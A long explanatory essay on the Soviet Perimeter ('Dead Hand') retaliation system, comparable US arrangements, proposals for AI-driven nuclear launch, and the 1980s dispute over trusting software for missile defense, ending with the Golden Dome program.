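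Soviet officers gave mixed accounts in later interviews. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a former chief of the General Staff, did not remember Able Archer by name and had felt no immediate threat of war, though he considered the larger set of exercises that included it among NATO's most dangerous. Andrian Danilevich, a military strategist, recalled frightening moments in 1983 but no sense on the General Staff that an attack was imminent. He thought the KGB exaggerated what it did not understand. Viktor Yesin, who dealt with medium-range missiles at rocket force headquarters, said that his forces went on combat alert. "We knew that NATO was doing an exercise," he said, but they could not completely rule out a strike. Vitalii Kataev, an adviser on the defense industry, remembered the early 1980s as "a pre-wartime period".

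These recollections suggest a precaution more than a belief that war was days away, but they do not support the view that the fear was only propaganda. Defense Minister Dmitry Ustinov wrote in *Pravda* that November that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment. He had a political motive to say this publicly, but a confidential General Staff journal repeated the warning to Soviet officers. A CIA study (1997) also judged that genuine fear was closer to the truth than disinformation. The National Security Archive, which takes the danger very seriously, accepts that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch.

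The KGB's sense of urgency faded during 1984, as the expected attack failed to come. In January 1985, when the acting head of the London station tried to discuss RYaN with a senior colleague in Moscow, the colleague answered with "a strong Russian expletive". Headquarters nevertheless continued the program, which still ranked third among the KGB's collection priorities in the summer of 1989.

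## Perimeter and other ways of authorizing retaliation in advance

The KGB hoped to learn of an American attack days ahead, but good intelligence would not have helped Soviet leaders who died in the first minutes of a war. The military therefore worked on conditional authority, which means deciding in advance what will happen if nobody can decide later. This is hard to carry out because a person or machine has to establish, during a war and with most communications gone, that the people who should decide are dead.

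Perimeter was a Soviet system for sending launch orders by rocket if the leadership had been destroyed. It relied on sensors, a small crew and conditions fixed in advance. Since 1992, the people who built, commanded or studied it have disagreed about whether the crew had anything to decide.

### Why Moscow feared for its leaders

Only a few men in Moscow could order a Soviet launch. If an attack killed them and destroyed the central command post, the surviving missiles might never receive an order, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference book that Podvig edited. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said that an order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site from Moscow, but that this speed was useless if nobody in Moscow was left to send it.

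John Hines interviewed Korobushin in December 1992, as part of a series of interviews with former Soviet officials for a Pentagon contractor. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) published records of the interviews in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, many of them summaries written from notes. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) point out in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that nearly everyone the interviewers asked had believed the United States was preparing a first strike.

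The leaders were another weak point. Leonid Brezhnev "trembled" during a 1972 exercise when someone asked him to push a button, and he wanted the defense minister's assurance that it was only an exercise. After a stroke in 1976 he did very little. Konstantin Chernenko, who took over in 1984, spent much of his term in a hospital bed.

Work on Perimeter began in 1974, according to Beudot's essay *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, which draws on David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009). Popular accounts often explain the system as a response to the Pershing II missiles, but these reached West Germany only in late 1983, so they cannot have started the project. They did increase Soviet fear of a strike on the leadership. Kataev, the defense industry adviser, told Hines that the Pershings could have had no target except the leadership in Moscow, since they could not reach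 most Soviet missiles.

### From activation to launch

Ryabikhin notes that almost nothing about Perimeter comes from official sources. Even so, designers, officers and outside researchers agree fairly well on the order of events.

The system was off in peacetime. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could trigger it, Korobushin said, "It is to be activated only during a crisis." The supreme commander would probably give the authorization together with the preliminary command, which readied the whole launch network. According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), the General Staff then sent a "fail deadly" message to a radio station near Moscow, which could act alone from then on. The message contained part of the unlock codes, which the General Staff otherwise kept to itself so that nobody below could launch without permission.

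Sensors then monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. Korobushin said they detected light, radioactivity and overpressure (the sudden rise in air pressure that a blast causes). Viktor Surikov, an engineer who worked on the design, also mentioned seismic shocks.

If the sensors registered explosions, the equipment tested the links to the General Staff. According to HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a radio hobbyists' site, the system shut down if the links still worked and between 15 minutes and an hour passed with no further sign of attack, because officials who could order a counterattack were presumably alive. If the links were dead, launch authority went to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

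According to Beudot, three duty officers worked in a sphere deep underground. They could launch the command rockets if all three conditions on their checklist were met: the leadership had given permission in advance, nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil, and contact with the leadership had been lost.

Perimeter's command missiles were ballistic missiles that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. According to Korobushin, their silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimeter, compared with a little over 100 for ordinary Soviet silos. The missiles would fly above the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and its codes. An ICBM in a silo could receive the order and launch without any action by its crew. Submarines and bombers could probably receive it too, but their crews would still have had to carry it out.

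The conditions can be written as a rule. Let *A* mean that the leaders have given advance permission, *E* that the sensors register explosions, and *C* that contact with the leaders exists. Then

authority passes to the bunker if A and E and not C

Each added condition makes an accidental transfer less likely, but *E* and *not C* are not independent. A single nuclear explosion near Moscow, whether from an accident or a third country's missile, could produce the flash, blast and radiation and also cut the lines, a common-mode failure caused by a real event. The officers might then find every condition on the checklist met when the United States had done nothing. None of these accounts explains how they would have known who had attacked.

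### The test of November 13, 1984

American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that day, launched 40 minutes apart, and saw nothing remarkable in them. Blair later interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated key details.

By his account, the General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, began the exercise by activating the radio station near Moscow. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket, a converted SS-20, at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order. One SS-18 left its silo and flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

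The test is strong evidence for the last part of the chain, in which one rocket launches another by radio, but poor evidence for the earlier part. Nobody set off a nuclear weapon for the sensors to detect, and tracking data could not show whether an officer at the station had made a decision, followed a procedure or done nothing.

Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist in the rocket forces, had the job of perfecting what West Hawaii Today (2012) calls a "troubled system, partially automatic". The newspaper reports that the system entered service in 1985, while Ryabikhin, citing the Russian defense ministry's website, gives 1986.

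### Did a person have to act?

In a New York Times article in October 1993, Blair wrote that a small team had to be present for certain mechanical procedures and that everything else was automatic. Other specialists whom the newspaper consulted thought this unlikely but by no means impossible, according to The Independent. Such a team is in the loop only in the sense that the launch would fail without it, because Blair described no decision for it to make. He seems to have later come closer to describing Perimeter as fully automatic. Burr and Savranskaya cite a 2003 article of his among the works that describe Perimeter as entering service with an automatic trigger.

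In Yarynich's account, the crew had a real decision to make. He called it a "last layer of sanity" and doubted that the officers would fire, since there would be little point once half the globe lay in ruins. Hoffman's account, which relies partly on Yarynich, is similar. In remarks reproduced by Daily Kos (2009), Hoffman said that Soviet planners had drawn up a fully automatic version, the real "Dead Hand", but built a "human firewall" instead because even they found it too risky to leave the decision to computers. Unlike Yarynich, though, he thought that well-drilled officers would "naturally push the button" when the checklist was complete.

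The Russian testimony conflicts. Korobushin told Hines in 1992 that a system already in place would automatically launch every remaining missile, without anyone pushing a button, even if all the leaders and command centers were gone. Nine months later Surikov told Hines that he and his subordinates had designed such a trigger. His institute's director and the party secretary for military industry approved it, but Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, turned it down on the advice of a trusted general, and it "was never realized". Hines and colleagues noted that this general was Korobushin. General Andrian Danilevich also said that the military had explored automatic systems, found them too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped.

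Surikov is the better witness on this point. He had little reason to invent the rejection of his own design, whereas Korobushin had a reason to make the system sound unstoppable, since he brought it up to show that an American plan to attack the Soviet leadership would have been futile. The record of Korobushin's interview is also a summary by a colleague of Hines, so the wording may not be his own. Still, Korobushin had been responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, and it is hard to see how he could have been honestly mistaken.

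*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* supports Surikov and describes a version of Perimeter that planners rejected. In this original plan, leaders who saw the first signs of an attack could start the system and then had a fixed time to stop it. The rockets would launch unless an order to stop arrived, which put people on the loop. The planners worried that they might be unable to stop the program once it was running, and the chapter concludes that "by all indications" they never deployed this version.

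| Claim | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| A rocket could relay a launch order to an ICBM | American tracking in 1984 and Blair's interviews | Documented |
| Perimeter was on duty in 2011 | Statement by the rocket forces' commander | Documented |
| Leaders had to activate it in a crisis | Korobushin, Blair and others | Testimony, consistent |
| Sensors watched for nuclear explosions | Korobushin, Surikov and Blair | Testimony, consistent |
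| Bunker officers decided whether to launch | Yarynich, through Hoffman | Testimony, disputed |
| A fully automatic trigger entered service | Korobushin | Testimony, contradicted by Surikov and Danilevich |
| Artificial intelligence runs the command post | Unconfirmed reports that Ryabikhin repeats | Conjecture |

Perimeter bypassed the thousands of people who normally stood between a launch order and the missiles. This automation is much less disputed than the system's trigger, but the dispute over the trigger has drawn attention away from it. According to Beudot, many Soviet officers telephoned headquarters during exercises to confirm a launch order before carrying it out. Even if Yarynich was right about the trigger, Perimeter removed the chance for many crews to refuse and left the decision to about three officers, who had lost contact with everyone they could have called.

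Those officers could stop a launch, which meets one of the conditions Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. But they lacked most of the knowledge needed to use that power well, because they would have learned about the war mainly from the same sensor readings and silent communication lines that had triggered the transfer of the decision to them. Their best reason to refuse would have been moral, as Yarynich supposed, and it would have applied equally to a real attack and a false alarm.

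### Its status today

General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, confirmed in a 2011 newspaper interview that Perimeter existed and was still on combat duty. There is no official explanation of how it works now. The designers first used modified SS-17 and SS-20 missiles as command rockets, and later used the mobile SS-25. By the time of the chapter in Podvig's book, Perimeter apparently served as a reserve channel, and a person at the central or a reserve command center had to order the rockets' launch.

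That is weak evidence for claims about the present, because Russia has since replaced much of its command network. Ryabikhin also describes plans for a new generation that sends orders directly to the launchers. Perimeter was once special for this ability, but the new network would use it in ordinary operation.

### What the United States had instead

American planners addressed parts of the same problem with separate measures. The main one was predelegation, which gave named commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. Dwight Eisenhower approved the first instructions in the late 1950s. Blair writes that some version remained in force at least until the mid-1980s and that, like Perimeter, it required conditions such as lost contact with national authorities and signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He called it an American doomsday machine with "less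 technical gadgetry" than Perimeter but more people who could start it.

The Emergency Rocket Communications System, which the Air Force operated from 1963 to 1991, used a few rockets with transmitters in place of warheads. The later ones were Minuteman missiles in Missouri. A crew could load a recorded emergency message, which the rocket would broadcast to the forces below. Korobushin complained to Hines that American flying command posts could start a launch with the president's recorded voice, and said that in 1977 the Soviet Union had developed something "similar but better". He may have been thinking of a garbled report of this system.

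The Bomb Alarm System, which the telegraph company Western Union ran for the Air Force in the 1960s, reported nuclear explosions but could not launch weapons. Optical sensors on poles surrounding about 100 cities, bases and radar sites detected the flash of a nuclear weapon and sent a signal before the blast could destroy them. On the display boards at command posts, green meant normal, yellow a lost connection and red an explosion.

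| | Detects explosions | Who decides | What the order does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Yes | Bunker officers, by most accounts | Can launch silo missiles directly |
| Predelegation | No | A senior commander | Goes to crews, who must act |
| Emergency Rocket Communications System | No | Whoever has authority to send the message | Goes to crews, who must act |
| Bomb Alarm System | Yes | Nobody | No order |

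In the mid-1960s the United States therefore had a counterpart for nearly every part of Perimeter, but people connected the parts. An alarm lit a lamp, an officer interpreted it, a commander gave an order, and crews turned keys. This arrangement was slower, and an attack could break it at more points.

It also gave people a chance to notice a fault. When a power failure blacked out the northeastern United States in November 1965, the alarms in the region should have turned yellow. Because of wiring errors, two in different cities turned red, the same pattern a nuclear attack on the power grid would have produced. An emergency planning center went on full alert, but nobody launched a weapon. Explosion sensors are less prone to false alarms than launch sensors, but in this case a lost connection and a false sign of an explosion occurred together, and those are two of Perimeter's three conditions.

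Perimeter looks safer than predelegation in peacetime, provided that it really was off. Soviet leaders had to switch it on, whereas Blair's description suggests that predelegation was a standing arrangement, so an American commander could have misjudged an isolated crisis on any day. Once war has started, predelegation looks safer, because a senior commander with a staff and several radio links could find out far more than the three men in Perimeter's sphere, and could choose a limited reply or none.

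### Did Perimeter let Soviet leaders wait?

Yarynich and another Soviet veteran, Alexander Zheleznyakov, argued that Perimeter made war less likely. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes their argument from a 2009 article in Wired. They said a leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch on Perimeter and wait, instead of having to choose between firing at once and perhaps never firing. If the radar had detected a flock of geese, Perimeter would stand down. If the attack was real, somebody would retaliate even if the leader died. Zheleznyakov said the aim was to "cool down all these hotheads and extremists" on the Soviet side.

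The logic is sound as far as it goes, but waiting endangers the missiles as well as the men who command them. Let *s* be the share of missiles that survive an attack and *k* the chance that a launch order reaches them. The expected share available for retaliation after waiting is

s × k

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of the missiles would survive a first strike and that, without Perimeter, a launch order would get through 20 percent of the time. A leader who waits would then launch 6 percent of the force on average. If Perimeter raises the chance of a successful order to 90 percent, the average rises to 27 percent. Firing on warning might launch 90 percent. Perimeter makes the expected retaliation after waiting more than four times as large, but a leader who cares mainly about the size of the retaliation still has a reason to fire early.

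How much Perimeter reduced the pressure to launch early depends on whether Soviet leaders feared losing their command or their missiles more. A few dozen surviving missiles could have destroyed the largest American cities, so a leader who only wanted to be sure of retaliating could wait. Surikov, however, told Hines that knowledgeable Soviet officials did not trust their forces to absorb an attack and respond effectively, and preferred to strike first if war seemed certain. Korobushin said his main objective had been a control system that allowed a launch as soon as an attack was detected, and he thought he had achieved it. The Soviet military was therefore developing the means to launch faster while also building a system that gave leaders a reason to wait.

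The other difficulty is that Podvig thinks the Soviet plan already required leaders to wait for nuclear explosions. If he is right, Perimeter only made that plan more believable to the people who would have had to follow it, which is a smaller but real benefit. No Soviet leader is known to have activated Perimeter and then held back, so the claim that it helped leaders wait rests on the designers' reasoning and on the memories of people who had reason to be proud of their work.

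The benefit has to be weighed against whatever risk Perimeter added while it was on. Leaders would have activated it in a crisis, when false alarms were most dangerous, and part of the unlock codes would then have left the General Staff's control. Nobody outside Russia can quantify that risk. It was probably smaller than the risk of launching on a satellite warning, because Perimeter required explosions before a launch. But that comparison holds only if having Perimeter made leaders more patient.

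### A deterrent that the enemy did not know about

A guarantee of retaliation can deter an attacker only if the attacker knows about it. Perimeter stayed secret until after the Soviet Union collapsed, and American analysts who watched the 1984 test did not understand it. Hoffman called the secrecy a dangerous mistake because an American president who knew about Perimeter would have had less reason to think that killing the Soviet leadership could prevent retaliation.

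This is a strong objection to any claim that Perimeter itself deterred the United States during the Cold War. American leaders would have expected some retaliation even without Perimeter, above all from submarines, and that expectation may have deterred them. The secrecy could even have been harmful in a war. American planners had chosen Soviet command posts as targets, partly because they believed this would give Moscow more to fear. If the United States had attacked those posts in a limited strike, it might have met the conditions for a massive Soviet launch without knowing they existed.

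One reason for keeping Perimeter secret was that the United States would otherwise have learned which bunkers, antennas and rockets to attack first. Secrecy does not weaken Zheleznyakov's argument, because Perimeter was supposed to restrain Soviet leaders, who knew about it. It does undermine the argument that Perimeter deterred the Soviet Union's enemies, since they could not have been frightened by a system they did not know about.

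### A proposal for an American version

In August 2019 two American defense analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States needed a "dead hand" of its own. They thought hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones would leave a president too little time to respond. They proposed a system based on artificial intelligence, with responses chosen in advance, that would detect an attack, decide and direct the nuclear forces.

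The proposal borrowed Perimeter's nickname but left out its best safeguard, which was that Perimeter acted only after nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. A system meant to respond before an attack arrives would have to act on tactical warning, which makes it closer to automatic launch on warning. It would have to reject false alarms like NORAD's simulated attack of November 1979 without officers to dismiss them.

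Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the head of the Pentagon's artificial intelligence center, rejected the idea within weeks. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) collects other researchers' objections. Automated systems fail, as a flight control program did in two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. They can act too fast for anyone to correct them, and an enemy might hack them. A machine-learning system also has a weakness that Perimeter's fixed rules did not, because it learns from examples and there are no real examples of a nuclear war between two nuclear powers.

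Lowther and McGiffin could answer that a president with five minutes to decide by telephone is not reliable either, and that an enemy who expects to paralyze the president may be tempted to try. That is a fair description of the problem, but the United States has other ways to address it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, recommend forces that can survive a first strike, which would make automation much less useful. American submarines at sea can already wait before retaliating, and predelegation could provide for the loss of the president without relying on software to assess an attack. In ChinaTalk's interview *Nukes and AI*, the guests argue that the United States does not need an automated nuclear chain of command but that Russia does.

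### Are automated threats more believable?

Another argument for automation concerns threats that a sane leader would not want to carry out. If a country threatens nuclear war over a limited quarrel with another nuclear power, its opponent may reasonably expect it to back down at the last moment. Handing the decision to a computer that fires when someone crosses a line removes the option of backing down. In theory, this makes the threat more credible, much as a driver in a game of chicken gains an advantage by visibly throwing away the steering wheel.

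Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere if NATO attacked the invading troops with missiles or aircraft. In one version, humans would make Russia's launch decision. In the other, an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. In both versions, participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

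| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make Russian nuclear use seem likelier? | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No, about 39% in both versions |
| Did it reduce support for defying the threat? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by 9 points |
| Did it increase fear of an accidental launch? | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No |

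In the first experiment, 20 percent of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11 percent for the ordinary one. The automated version stated bluntly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers removed that sentence from the later experiments, which may be why the effect on support was weaker in the second.

The politicians were more willing to give way to the automated threat, although they did not think it made Russia more likely to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their own estimates when nobody could bargain with the decision-maker, or that they thought giving way would be easier to excuse to voters. Both explanations are guesses. The group was also small, and each member saw both versions, so the contrast may have led some to give the answers they thought were expected.

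These results are modest evidence that automation could strengthen a threat, and they concern a threat made to protect a conquest, whereas Perimeter was meant to retaliate after an attack had destroyed the government. The theory still applies to Perimeter in one respect, because an enemy who shared Yarynich's doubt that the duty officers would fire would have had less to fear. The same doubt was reassuring to anyone worried about an accident. A fully automatic trigger would have removed that doubt, along with the officers' ability to prevent an accidental launch.

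The experiments also left out the problem that defeated Perimeter as a deterrent. Participants were told by their intelligence services that the system was on, whereas in 1984 American intelligence watched Perimeter work and took it for a routine missile test. A government could hardly publish the program to prove its threat was automatic, since an enemy would search it for weaknesses, and a government that had built nothing could also claim to have such a system. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that this gives states a reason to bluff, but they think even a modest chance that the claim is true could make an opponent hesitate.

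## The 1980s dispute over trusting software with the decision

The designers of Perimeter had to decide how far to trust equipment they could never test in a nuclear war. In the 1980s, American computer scientists argued publicly about the same problem. People usually trust a program because it has done its job many times, and a program for fighting a nuclear war would have no such record. The dispute started with launch on warning and grew much larger when Ronald Reagan proposed a missile shield.

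### A lawsuit against launch on warning

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger to have launch on warning declared unconstitutional. A district court dismissed the suit in July 1984, and three Ninth Circuit judges heard the appeal a year later. The transcript, *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), gives Johnson's definition of the policy, which covered any set of procedures that allowed nuclear retaliation on an electronic warning, before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun.

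Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, argued that such a launch would violate the Constitution in two ways. Only Congress can declare war, and a launch in peacetime, perhaps caused by an error, would start a war before Congress could meet. She also argued that the policy delegated the president's judgment as commander in chief to a computer. Brisson conceded that Congress could resolve the first objection by approving the policy, but she held that it could not authorize a president to delegate his judgment to a machine.

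One judge stated the theory more sharply than she had, saying that if a computer would decide whether to strike, then installing the system was already a decision to go to war under certain conditions, and the president had made that decision without Congress.

John Penrose, the government's lawyer, argued that a court should not consider the policy at all, whether or not it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the Supreme Court's notorious ruling on slavery. He did not try to defend the policy itself. He relied on the political question doctrine, under which judges leave certain matters to the elected branches. He said the Constitution gave military and diplomatic affairs to Congress and the president, and judges had no manageable standard for resolving the case. He also thought Congress had approved the capability by paying for it. A judge answered that appropriating money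 did not amount to approval.

Another exchange went better for the government. A judge asked whether a president would have to wait for Congress if foreign bombers appeared over American soil, and Penrose said no. This is a good reply on the power to declare war, but it does little to answer the complaint about computers, because in the judge's example somebody had already identified the aircraft as bombers.

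The district court ruled that the dispute was not one for judges to decide. Johnson's litigation ended in 1988, when the Ninth Circuit ruled against him in an opinion by Judge Beezer. A federal court later cited that opinion alongside a ruling that people could not sue over nuclear tests whose dangers they shared with everyone else.

So no court examined whether a computer really held the decision or whether the software deserved trust. Formally the president still held the decision, but he would have depended on software he could not check.

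### Borning and the reliability of warning computers

Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, asked in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987) how far society should depend on computers for decisions like these. He had worked on the question with Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group that computer scientists in California had founded a few years earlier out of concern about nuclear war.

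Borning's article covered NORAD's false alarms, but its more general point was that design errors cause common-mode failures, because every copy of a program contains them. In 1965 the Gemini V spacecraft came down about 100 miles from its target because a programmer had left the Earth's motion around the sun out of the calculation. A backup computer running the same program would have produced the same wrong answer.

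Borning concluded that no known method could establish the reliability that launch on warning required, and that the United States should not adopt a policy that left so little room for error. Those who wanted to rely on the computers had to show that the chance of a disastrous error was extremely small, and they had no way to do so. Borning therefore did not need a failure rate, which a collection of famous failures could not provide because people rarely write about software that works.

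Another essay of the period, *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, pointed out how easily people avoided this burden. Few on either side of the debate clearly understood what computers could do, so assigning a machine a task plainly too hard for a person could make the task sound feasible.

### Why a missile shield left no time for a president

In March 1983 Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research program that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as Star Wars. Its planners wanted to attack missiles in every phase of flight, and the first phase was the most valuable one to attack.

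The Eastport Study Group, a panel that advised the program on computing, explains why in *Summer Study 1985* (1985). A missile is hot, large and fragile while its motor burns. Afterwards it releases about ten warheads, possibly with decoys, so a defense that waits has many more targets to find. The warheads then coast for 20 to 30 minutes before falling through the atmosphere, where the last chance to stop them may last only 40 seconds.

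The motor burns for just a few minutes, however, and an interceptor has to arrive before it stops. Suppose that sensors take one minute to detect and track a missile, and that an orbiting interceptor averages eight kilometers a second. These figures are invented, apart from the 2,000-kilometer range, which the panel assumed for its weapons. The time left for a decision is the burn time, minus one minute, minus the interceptor's flight time:

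| Distance to the missile | Time left if the motor burns 5 minutes | Time left if it burns 2½ minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 500 km | About 3 minutes | Under 30 seconds |
| 1,000 km | About 2 minutes | None |
| 2,000 km | None | None |

Brzezinski had thought a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. A missile shield would almost always need its order sooner, and the Soviet Union could shorten the time further by building faster-burning missiles. Lasers would remove an interceptor's flight time, but they have to stay on a target for a while to damage it, and the panel did not expect them in an early system.

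In April 1984, members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked officials who would make the decision. George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, and Robert Cooper, the head of the Pentagon's research agency, indicated that a computer might have to. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president that he was out of the decision, and Keyworth said he certainly hadn't. When Senator Joseph Biden said the president might make a mistake, Cooper suggested that technology might make that impossible. Biden replied that he was now convinced he didn't want Cooper running the program.

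Cooper's answer assumed that the software would be right, which the critics doubted. The panel had a more careful reason for accepting automation. It insisted on human control of offensive nuclear forces but thought a purely defensive force might need less, since none of the proposed space weapons could damage anything on the ground. Johnson's lawyer had made the same distinction when she told the judges that the suit did not cover Star Wars interceptors.

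The distinction is reasonable, but a false interception could still do harm. A shield that mistook a Soviet space launch for an attack would destroy a rocket, perhaps with a crew aboard, and Soviet officers would have to work out why American weapons had started firing. The panel expected some of the shield's sensors to also supply the warning a president would use to decide whether to retaliate, and argued that they could give people more time to decide. Accurate data could do that, but a sensor error would affect both the shield and the president's decision at the same time.

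### Parnas's case and the panel's reply

David Parnas explained in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* why he had resigned from the same panel on June 28, 1985. His criticism was hard to dismiss because, as The New York Times (1985) reported, he had helped write the battle software for a Navy attack aircraft, still advised the Navy, and did not object to weapons development in general. He thought scientists had a duty to tell the president that they had "no technological magic" for what he wanted.

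Parnas claimed that nobody could have good grounds for trusting the program, not that nobody could write it. His argument had four main premises. The Eastport panel, which finished its report that December and thanked him in it, accepted more of them than one might expect.

Programmers would have to specify in advance what an attack would look like. The Soviet Union would design its missiles and decoys to defeat those assumptions, and nobody could predict which satellites and communication links would survive the first minutes of an attack.

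The panel found that the contractors' designs depended too much on central coordination. It proposed small groups of satellites that could each fight alone, which was a good answer to the loss of equipment. Tight coordination, for instance to stop two satellites from shooting at the same missile, improved performance by only about 20 percent, and the panel was willing to give that up for a simpler program. It had much less to say about wrong assumptions. If every group used the same rule for recognizing decoys, every group would fail to recognize the same ones.

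Engineers find most errors in a system by using it under real conditions, which for a missile shield would require a nuclear attack. The panel agreed that no full-scale test was possible short of war, but noted that the same was true of American nuclear missiles, which people trusted anyway. If missiles hit their targets in 16 of 20 trials, planners can expect about 80 percent of the force to do so, because a fault in one missile does not generally cause a fault in another. The panel hoped that engineers could judge a decentralized shield in the same way, by testing its parts.

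The comparison depends on the parts failing independently. If 100 satellites each work in 80 percent of tests and fail independently, about 80 will work in a battle, and the chance that fewer than 60 will is negligible. But if they share a program, a real attack could trigger an error that disables all of them. A 10 percent chance of such an error lowers the expected number of working satellites only to 72, so the average hides the risk of total failure. Tests of single satellites would not reveal the error, because it appears only under attack.

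Even without a single failure, it takes about 3,000 realistic trials to be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. No realistic trials were available for a nuclear attack.

The panel proposed to fill the gap with simulation. Several teams would build separate simulators and check them against one another, and the working system in orbit would regularly process simulated data. These tests might well have exposed programs that run smoothly until they are overloaded, a danger the panel described and SAGE had also faced. Feeding simulated data to the working system also risked a repeat of NORAD's false alarm of November 1979, this time in a system that might fire by itself.

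Programs for ordinary weapons improve because programmers correct them after the first failures, sometimes in the field. Parnas pointed out that a nuclear war might last 30 to 90 minutes, so the software's first real use would also be its last, and programmers would have no time to correct it.

The panel agreed that a program of this size would contain errors and said that designers should plan to tolerate them. It held that an error mattered only if it was critical. Errors in the Space Shuttle's software had delayed launches, but none had ever turned up in the critical code for ascent and descent. The Shuttle was a fair example of careful programming, but it had flown repeatedly by then, and nobody had been trying to make its software fail.

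Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification, but they cannot prove mathematically that the specification is right for the conditions the program will face. A flawless proof of the Gemini program would have confirmed that it met a specification that left out the Earth's motion around the sun. The panel did not dispute this, and it warned the Pentagon not to expect program verification or artificial intelligence to be sufficient by themselves.

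The remaining disagreement between Parnas and the panel was largely about the purpose of the shield. Parnas was judging a system that people would have to trust enough to give up nuclear deterrence, as Reagan's speech had suggested. The panel did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, but thought they could be useful if they made Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed, which a shield can do even if its owner isn't sure it works.

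Parnas clearly had the better argument about Reagan's goal. The panel's position on the more modest goal was defensible if someone built the decentralized system it described. The panel's own findings were discouraging, because the contractors had designed the sensors and weapons first and treated the coordinating software as a late addition costing less than 5 percent of the total.

The dispute spread well beyond the panel. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky (2023) recalls covering a debate at MIT between four prominent computer scientists for CPSR's newsletter. The national press covered it too. At Berkeley, an assistant professor circulated a petition, reproduced in *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*, that called the program "technically dubious and politically unwise". The United States never built the shield, so the dispute was never settled in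 practice.

### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered a new national missile shield on January 27, 2025, according to the Department of Defense's *Senior Defense Officials Field Questions on Next-Gen Missile Defense Shield*. The shield, now called Golden Dome, would again put interceptors in orbit. *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein* (2026), the program director's written testimony to the Senate, estimates the cost at about $185 billion through 2035. Guetlein plans to have a working capability by the summer of 2028 if the program is funded. In August 2026 he warned that the program was in peril because the White House had requested about 97 percent of its 2027 funding through a disputed budget procedure, according to Defense One's *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (2026).

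Officials have given Golden Dome a narrower task than Reagan gave his missile shield. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026), Marc Berkowitz, the Pentagon's space policy chief, listed accidental, unauthorized, rogue, decapitation and coercive attacks as the threats it is meant to counter, and called it a complement to nuclear deterrence. Parnas's argument against relying on a shield instead of deterrence therefore mostly does not apply to Golden Dome. His premises still apply to its software. They apply most strongly to a decapitation attack, in which a capable enemy tries to kill the national leadership, because the enemy would choose the conditions and the software would have only one chance to work.

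Missile defense also now has a combat record, which it lacked in 1985. Lieutenant General Heath Collins, head of the Missile Defense Agency, told the senators that his staff analyzed data from current fighting every day, that crews had changed tactics within a day of seeing an enemy do so, and that the agency had sent out hundreds of updates in two years. This is the cycle of use and repair that Parnas thought a shield could never have. It is good evidence for regional defenses against repeated conventional attacks, but much weaker evidence for interceptors in orbit facing a first nuclear salvo. Collins called large, mixed salvos "a very tough problem".

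The program has followed some of the Eastport panel's advice. Guetlein made the command network his first priority, and the first large tests concentrated on software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). It is less clear whether the design is decentralized in the panel's sense. Guetlein promised in his written statement that all components "can operate independently", mainly so that the Pentagon can replace one without rebuilding the rest. He told the senators that Golden Dome differs from defenses abroad that have to work alone, and that he expected better aiming from networking everything and applying artificial intelligence to the combined data. He also said that some parts could work while disconnected, but he gave no figures for how well they would perform, which is what matters for the panel's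 method of testing.

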